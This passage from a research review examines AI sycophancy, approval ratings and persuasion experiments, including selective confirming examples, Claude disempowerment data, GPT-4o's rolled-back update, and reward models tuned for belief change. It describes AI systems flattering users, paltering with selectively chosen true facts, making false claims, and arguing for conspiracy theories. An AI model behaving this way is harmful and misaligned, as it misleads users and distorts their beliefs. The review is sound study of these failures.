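Confidence should be measured separately because people can become more or less sure of an opinion without changing it. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times higher with the objective persona than with the baseline, but the interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6), and the overall test across personas narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points across all discussions, with no significant difference between personas, so discussing a subject may make people more confident whether or not the assistant flatters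 them.

### One-sided facts and validation

Larger experiments have detected small effects on opinion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people rated their attitude to gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no special instructions. A control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs.

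Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

If these are points on a 100-point scale, 2.68 points is about a tenth of a step on the five-point scale that Naveed and Fain used. The published interval for their directional result implies a standard error of about 0.10 steps, so they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 steps. To detect a tenth of a step with the same reliability, they would have needed about seven times as many people. Their finding on opinion change is therefore compatible with that of Rathje and colleagues.

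The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of taking a participant's side from the effect of supplying facts. The sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots each came in two versions, one that supplied facts and one that didn't. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots didn't supply facts, the researchers found no difference in extremity. People's enjoyment depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated their views.

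This result is the most useful for telling the two failures apart because it suggests that different parts of a reply cause them. Warm agreement made the conversation pleasant, and one-sided facts changed participants' attitudes. An assistant could therefore win approval through validation alone, without changing anyone's politics. But each version had fewer than 300 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of validation on attitudes. Enjoyment is also only one form of approval, and raters asked to judge accuracy might give more credit for the facts.

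### True examples chosen to fit a guess

Political attitudes have no correct answer, so a more extreme attitude is not necessarily a worse one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a known solution to study how an assistant can make people more confident without telling them anything false. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule they follow.

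Imagine a player who considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers". The second is correct. For simplicity, suppose that one in five sequences drawn at random under the correct rule happens to go up by two. The player tells a chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up by two, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example. If she assumes that the example is a random one, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence in the narrow rule:

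(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

A second example of the same kind raises her confidence to 96%, and a third to 99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the examples is wrong. The chatbot picked sequences that fit her guess, so it would have shown her numbers going up by two whichever rule was true. An example that is equally likely under both rules is no evidence for either, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%.

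Random examples would soon have corrected her. Each has an 80% chance of breaking the pattern she guessed, as 14-2-8 does, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of three will. The selective chatbot never lies, but it leaves out the examples that would have disproved her guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what the player has already seen and d₁ the chatbot's new example. If players choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, and the chatbot draws each example from the rule that the player guessed, then

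average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

In the invented case, half of the players guess the narrow rule and become 83% sure of it. The other half guess the broad rule and get random even numbers. One in five of them sees a sequence that goes up by two and also becomes 83% sure of the narrow rule, while the rest see one that rules it out. Every player has become more certain, but the group is no closer to the truth, because its average belief in the narrow rule is still 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × (0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 0%) = 50%.

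This argument requires only that players be unaware of how the chatbot chose its examples, not that they prefer agreement or ignore unwelcome evidence. A player who knew the chatbot was choosing examples to suit her would have no reason to become more confident.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The correct rule was again that all three numbers are even. The main results were:

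| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Ones that fit the rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Ones that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to be enthusiastic and validating but was not told which sequences to offer, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

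The effect on confidence is much clearer than the effect on discovery. Discovery did not differ significantly between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that broke it (p = 0.143). The much larger difference between random sequences and GPT-5.1's own choices was significant, but that comparison was unplanned. People in the random group were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fit their guess), which could have distorted the figures somewhat.

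Most people in the random group never found the rule, but their confidence fell, so they were at least aware that they had not found it. Among people who failed to find the rule, those who had seen only confirming sequences became 10.5 points more confident, while those who had seen disconfirming ones became 15.8 points less confident. A questionnaire that recorded only their guesses would not have shown this difference.

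An evaluator who checked each output against a gold label would also have missed the problem, because every confirming sequence was a correct example of the rule and there were no errors for raters to overlook. The problem lay in which examples were selected, and it could be detected only by measuring what participants believed afterwards. Batista and Griffiths did not ask participants to rate the chatbot, so their experiment cannot show whether the added confidence made participants approve of it more.

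### When a sycophantic assistant helps

Unlike a chatbot that can only offer number sequences, an ordinary assistant may agree with a user and still be useful by mentioning something the user overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or choosing investments. Each person did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an assistant or went straight to the decision. The study therefore had a group that received no advice, which Cheng and colleagues' study lacked.

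The ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. People therefore had some reason to be more confident, so a rise in confidence after talking to a sycophantic assistant does not by itself show that the assistant misled anyone.

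Another version was instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. It brought them closer together less than the ordinary version did, and their decisions were not significantly more or less polarised than without a conversation (p = 0.34). Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

Extra flattery therefore lowered approval here but raised it in the experiments by Cheng and Rathje. Those experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one. Naveed and Fain made a similar comparison and found no significant gain in approval over the baseline. People seem to dislike contradiction more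 reliably than they enjoy additional agreement. The subject may also matter, since someone who has quarrelled with a friend probably wants reassurance more than someone estimating a tax bill does.

### One reply with both effects

Participants in Rathje's experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, people called the assistant objective or fair about equally often whether it was told to take their side or to condemn them. These people misjudged how impartial the assistant was, which is a blind spot even though a taste for agreement is not in itself one. They had only just met the assistant, so they probably had this blind spot already.

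The same reply can also change the person who rates it. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he skipped his brother's wedding over an old argument, and it answers that he did nothing wrong. He gives it a thumbs-up because that is what he hoped to hear, and the conversation makes him more certain that he was right. The next day, another assistant suggests that he apologise, and he gives it a thumbs-down that he would not have given before. His thumbs-up came mostly from a taste he already had, but the first assistant contributed to the thumbs-down by strengthening his belief that he was right.

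None of these experiments collected the second rating. Participants rated the assistant they had just used, so their ratings combine any effect of the new belief with the pleasure of being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues could have separated the two by asking both groups to rate the same two replies to a similar quarrel, one supportive and one critical, and checking whether the flattered group rated the critical reply lower than the other group did. The measured changes in belief make an effect on approval plausible, but they don't show how much a one-point rise in conviction changes approval.

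We can also learn little from these experiments about what training on approval would produce, because no model was trained on the participants' ratings. Researchers had instructed most of the sycophantic assistants to behave as they did. The assistants took their position from the user, unlike models told to argue for a position chosen in advance. Some were ordinary commercial models, which companies had trained partly on human feedback, and GPT-4o wrote the flattering replies about imagined disputes without being told to flatter.

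A model trained on enjoyment ratings might behave differently from one instructed to agree. If people enjoy validation but one-sided facts shift their attitudes, training on enjoyment would reward validation directly. It would reward the facts only if they also raised the rating or tended to come with validation. Such a model could become very good at pleasing people while changing their opinions less than the prompted chatbots did.

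## Weeks of use and ratings in real conversations

A single conversation with an assistant can change how people rate it and what they believe, but many people use the same assistant for months. Over that time, they might come to like flattery more, tire of it, or start to find other people disappointing by comparison. Researchers have looked for these changes in experiments lasting three or four weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of what ordinary users approved of.

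### What random assignment adds

Suppose a flattering assistant gets higher ratings in its users' fourth week than in their first. The increase could have several causes, which a time trend doesn't separate. The assistant may have changed its users, expectations of AI in general may have shifted, as they apparently did on Chatbot Arena, and people who disliked the assistant may have stopped using it.

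As with anchor items, a comparison group removes the general shift. If researchers randomly assign people to one of two chatbots, the groups also start out alike apart from chance. Let G(t) be the average rating that chatbot A gets from its users in session t, minus the average rating that chatbot B gets from its own users. Then

G(1) = advantage of A's outputs among people new to both chatbots

G(t) − G(1) = change in that advantage since the first session

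If both chatbots go on behaving as they did at the start, any change in the advantage must come from the raters.

Dropout can change a chatbot's average rating even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people use chatbot A, and half rate it 80 out of 100 and half rate it 40, for an average of 60. If 20 of the dissatisfied people leave, the average rises to (50 × 80 + 30 × 40) / 80 = 65. Equal dropout among users of A and a second chatbot, B, is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias in the comparison, because A could be losing mostly dissatisfied users while B loses mostly satisfied ones.

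### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 adults in the United States for three weeks. Three groups each had 12 conversations with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot and answered only the first and last surveys. The three versions had the same instructions on tone and style. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people by default, the researchers removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies in a second step.

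Participants chose from 16 topics that involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, they reported how helpful it was and how understood, good, and certain they felt. Each week they also reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family.

People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt more understood by it. Over the three weeks, only feeling understood rose, while the other measures stayed flat or declined slightly. Helpfulness is the measure closest to the approval that developers train on. Since it didn't rise, the sycophantic version's advantage seems to have come mainly from its replies rather than from people coming to like such replies more.

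The rise in feeling understood is better evidence that raters changed. It occurred with both the neutral and sycophantic versions but was steeper with the sycophantic one. Neither version retained information from earlier conversations, so neither could have adapted to its users over time, although the users may have become better at explaining themselves.

This feeling could affect a training signal based on choices. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice. The participants were new to these chatbots, so they already had the taste that the sycophantic version satisfied.

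After three weeks, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from its chatbot as from friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Because each group answered about a different chatbot, this result combines the appeal of the chatbot's replies with any change in the people who read them. The shift was already present early in the study.

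Satisfaction with real-world social interactions is easier to interpret because participants were judging something the chatbots had not produced. It averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That would be a change in the raters, but one that ratings of the chatbot would not capture. They had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

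The "more effortful" part of the title comes from another experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation each. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. The experiment measured predictions after a single conversation, so it does not show that talking to people actually became harder or that the effect grows over weeks.

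Of the people assigned to a chatbot for three weeks, 15.7% did not complete all 12 conversations. This share did not differ significantly between conditions, so dropout is a limited threat to the comparison.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity, to make the replies more personal or more formal. The "relationship-seeking" versions expressed emotions, claimed life experience and showed a personal interest in the user.

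After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was four points. In the notation above, G(1) is 11 and G(20) − G(1) is −7. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. General boredom with the study can't explain these opposite trends.

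Exposure therefore seems to change later ratings of an AI system, but here it reduced the more ingratiating chatbot's advantage. A developer who collects ratings only from new users would overestimate how much regular users enjoy a warm personality. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of chatbot and remained stable, so a reward model trained on those ratings alone would have learned little preference for warmth.

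The conversations may have become less interesting while the raters' standards stayed the same. A chatbot that keeps producing similar anecdotes is less engaging the twentieth time. In a second experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once, at the start, and a month later they only answered a survey. If some of them had instead had their only conversation in the fourth week, their ratings would have shown what new raters thought of the same chatbot at the same time.

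As enjoyment of the warm versions declined, attachment to them grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their sadness averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Thumbs-up ratings might reflect the declining enjoyment and return visits the growing attachment, so training on one could push a model in a different direction from training on the other.

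Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, but feeling understood rose in the American study. The two studies used different models and questions, and one varied warmth while the other varied agreement. Ratings evidently do not move in the same direction for every kind of chatbot over a few weeks of use.

### Choosing between an AI and a person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how a conversation affects whom people choose to talk to next. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

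Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to a chatbot preferred an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This looks like a large effect of talking to AI, but the preferences people had stated earlier suggest a different reading:

| Assigned partner | Preferred AI before the chat | Preferred AI after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 67.7% | 70.1% |
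| Another participant | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the change occurred among people who had talked to a human stranger. They found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected, and fear of judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing AI. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly and every group had a chat. Even so, the assigned partner clearly affected the later choice, but the human partners may have done more to attract people than the chatbots did.

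These experiments do not show whether later ratings of the AI changed, because nobody had a second conversation with it. People rated the chatbot's emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had predicted, but this compares a prediction with a rating made after the conversation.

People who had asked for AI rated the chatbot higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who had asked for a person. But a language model's empathy scores for the chatbot's replies did not differ between the two groups. People's prior preferences may therefore affect how highly they rate similar replies. If using AI makes people want it more, their later ratings could rise too, but this is a guess because people who ask for AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

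The month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and separately assigned them to use text or one of two voices. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a person.

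| Daily topic | Chose AI, first and last day | Chose a person, first and last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Among all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Every group used ChatGPT, so this is only a time trend. The share rose by 11.6 points with personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points with non-personal ones, so the topic appears to have made a difference of about 13 points.

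Dropout is a serious concern, since the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The rest withdrew, missed surveys or daily tasks, used the chatbot too little, or are missing for other reasons. People who disliked discussing their problems with a chatbot would have had good reason to stop, and their absence would make such conversations look more attractive than they are.

The first-day figures add to this concern. Randomly assigned groups should start with similar preferences, but 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI on the first day. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Selective dropout could have caused them, though the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Shi and colleagues still found a significant effect after adjusting for initial preferences,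 but that adjustment does not account for how much the people who left would have warmed to AI.

The month-long experiment also measured which partner participants chose, not whether they approved of particular replies. Participants might now prefer ChatGPT for personal matters but still judge each answer as strictly as before. A system trained on how often people return could benefit from that change in preference, while one trained on thumbs-up clicks might not.

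### Approval in real Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

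Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 |
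| Value judgments | A user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

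The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as users who sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. Approval fell well below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own, but it remained above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

Suppose a man sends his former partner a message that an assistant wrote for him, and she blocks him. He returns to the conversation and clicks thumbs-down, which corrects the training signal. But if the assistant has convinced a woman that her colleagues are spying on her, the signal stays uncorrected, because the answer still seems right to her and she has no reason to click thumbs-down. Like the man who came to believe that antibiotics cure colds, she may also penalise later replies that question her belief.

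The data fit this account but do not establish it, partly because of how the classifier recognised each outcome. It used regret as one of the main signs of a distorted action, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Its signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a thumbs-up. Some of the difference in approval therefore comes from how the categories were defined. A stronger test would identify the false belief or harmful action without using what the user said about the assistant.

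It is also unclear how many of the false beliefs came from Claude. In conversations that could distort beliefs, users most often sought validation and built on it when they got it. A user who arrived with a conspiracy theory and liked hearing it confirmed already had that taste before the conversation. Most of these conversations escalated, which suggests that some beliefs grew stronger or more elaborate, but the researchers had no measure of what people believed beforehand and could not follow users across conversations.

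The ratings were also voluntary, and people are more likely to rate a conversation that was unusually good or bad. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it may have had little to do with the troubling part. The classifier came within one severity level of human judgments more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can confuse a mild case, which the approval analysis excluded, with a moderate one.

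Timing could also have raised the approval figures. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. If all of these conversations had come from June 2025 onwards, their expected approval rate would have been about 83%, three points above the average for the whole period, even if users had rated them like any other conversation. Comparing conversations only with others from the same month would remove this effect.

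A reward model does not necessarily learn users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best reply from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew. The reward model had apparently not learned the preference in the thumbs-up data, but it did not favour disempowering replies less than others either.

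### Asking for approval later

One possible remedy is to ask users for ratings after they have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this, using language models as raters and giving them simulated hindsight. Models trained by ordinary RLHF scored higher on immediate satisfaction, but those trained with hindsight scored higher on later ratings and actual usefulness. Delayed ratings can therefore correct the training signal when raters discover what they first missed.

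Delayed approval works less well if the model has changed how the rater interprets the consequences. Suppose 80 of 100 users approve of some bad advice, and half of those 80 later see that it failed and withdraw their approval, leaving 40. Another model gives the same advice but also persuades most users that any failure is somebody else's fault, so only ten withdraw their approval, leaving 70. Training on delayed approval would favour the second model, although its advice is no better and its users understand less about what went wrong.

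After withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with a personality that people tire of or advice they come to regret, but users can also stay satisfied because they never learn that a belief is false.

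Before the release, users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers had doubts. According to OpenAI's longer account, the company judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The testers knew OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, so they applied a standard that ordinary users did not. But they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

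OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers. Users in the trial had little time to get used to the new version, so their approval probably reflected tastes they already had. The full release was also brief, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery before it began withdrawing the update.

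OpenAI has not published a comparison of how the same people rated ChatGPT before and after the episode. If it had chosen the trial users at random, it could have compared their ratings of the restored version with everyone else's. Both groups would have been rating the same model, so a lasting difference would have been evidence that the raters had changed. But the difference might have been small, because by then the other users had also used the sycophantic version for a few days.

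## Models optimised or instructed to change people's minds

Anthropic's researchers could see which Claude conversations users approved of, but had no measure of what those users believed beforehand. Persuasion researchers measure belief directly because their experiments are designed to change it. They collect less information about approval and rarely check whether a person whose belief has changed later rates other answers differently.

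### Opinions before and after

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models with 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the same statements again. They instructed the model to argue for a position chosen in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

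A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers subtracted this group's average final opinion from that of the people who talked to a model, adjusting for each person's starting opinion. The subtraction removes any drift that would have happened without an argument.

The average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more through conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. The study had enough participants to detect very small effects, such as the 0.43 points added by giving a model personal information about the participant. That effect is much weaker than the targeting Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

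### A reward model that predicts belief change

An ordinary reward model predicts which answer a rater will prefer. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, together with the participants' opinions before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict the change in belief.
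3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the persuading model wrote a new set of candidates.

RLHF usually adjusts the model that writes the answers. Here that model stayed the same, and the reward model only chose among its replies. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The method therefore improves the score very little if a model writes almost the same reply every time.

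Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among commercial frontier models the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, which left less to gain from choosing among them. They also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, but this did not significantly increase the models' persuasive effect.

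The gain on the open models shows that training on data about how people's opinions changed can make a model more persuasive. The reward was belief change, so the result doesn't show that training on approval would have the same effect. A model trained on approval would learn to persuade only if persuasive replies tended to get better ratings.

Ordinary commercial training can also make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than the reward model made. The researchers attribute this to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. They could not see OpenAI's methods, so their results don't show whether user ratings contributed.

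### Many claims and little checking

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, based on strategies such as storytelling or appealing to moral values. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model also favoured replies with more claims, without being instructed to.

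Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A language model with web search rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The automated ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (r = 0.84).

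False claims may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

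One conversation can therefore involve both failures. A person accepts a false claim because they already had a habit of not checking, and the opinion they form from it may then affect their later judgments.

There is good evidence that people miss false claims in these conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were false, people were barely more suspicious that the persuader was lying or making things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

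The same team tested whether the speed and length of the replies mattered. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. A restricted version wrote about 55 words and took a minute and a half, like the champion debaters in the study. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. The effect may have been smaller because people had more chance to question each claim, or because they saw fewer arguments. Delaying the long replies without shortening them would help separate these explanations.

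Checking every claim might still leave most of the persuasion intact. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, and moved opinions by 15.9 points. If each claim is worth 0.30 points, the inaccurate ones contributed

22.1 × 0.297 × 0.30 ≈ 2 points

This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing sets of instructions, not from removing individual claims. Still, it suggests that a tool that silently deleted the false claims would leave most of the effect in place, though people who saw several claims fail a check might stop trusting the rest.

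Part of the remaining change may come from a second blind spot, because someone who checks every claim can still forget that the model chose only claims that favour one side, as Batista and Griffiths's chatbot did with its number sequences. Some of the change may also be reasonable, since a good argument for a policy should move people. Policy opinions have no gold label, so these experiments cannot show how much of the persuasion was justified.

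### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on conspiracy theories, where the evidence usually favours one side. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a version of GPT-4o that argued for or against the theory, then asked them to rate it again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

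| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

Without an instruction to be truthful, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so each figure is a change over time and may include some drift. The gap between the two directions, almost 26 points in the first experiment, is more reliable because the researchers assigned the direction at random.

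The averages don't show how the size of individual changes differed. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 8% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by that much. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes.

The conversations also changed beliefs beyond the theory discussed. People's scores on a general questionnaire about conspiracies rose after a conversation in favour of one theory and fell after a conversation against it. These were carried-over beliefs, in the sense used earlier.

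### Persuading with true claims

Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than half but barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, where belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did try, the effect was still about two thirds smaller than with the standard model.

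The model could still mislead people with accurate statements. Under this instruction, its claims for and against the theories averaged 90 and 91 out of 100 for accuracy. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 8.2 points. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model can mention a suspicious detail and leave out its innocent explanation.

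A fact-checker who judges one claim at a time would approve most of what such a model writes, so the gold label has to cover the conclusion as well as the individual claims. Here the conspiracy theory supplies only an approximate label. The researchers accept that some conspiracies are real, and they let participants choose their own theories, so experts did not judge each one separately.

Being right may give a model more of an advantage when it argues with people who already feel sure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model argued against participants' initial answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Each question had two possible answers, one of them known to be right. Among people who had been 50% confident, the model was about one percentage point more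 likely to persuade them when its answer was right than when it was wrong. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who were uncertain, so their results may overstate how easily a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory.

### Higher ratings for the worse advice

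After the conversation, participants in the first conspiracy experiment also rated the AI:

| Measure | Argued for the theory | Argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

People saw the two versions as about equally unbiased, but they rated the pro-conspiracy version's arguments 0.33 standard deviations stronger. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the pro-conspiracy group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Training a model on those ratings would therefore modestly reward it for arguing for conspiracy theories that people find plausible.

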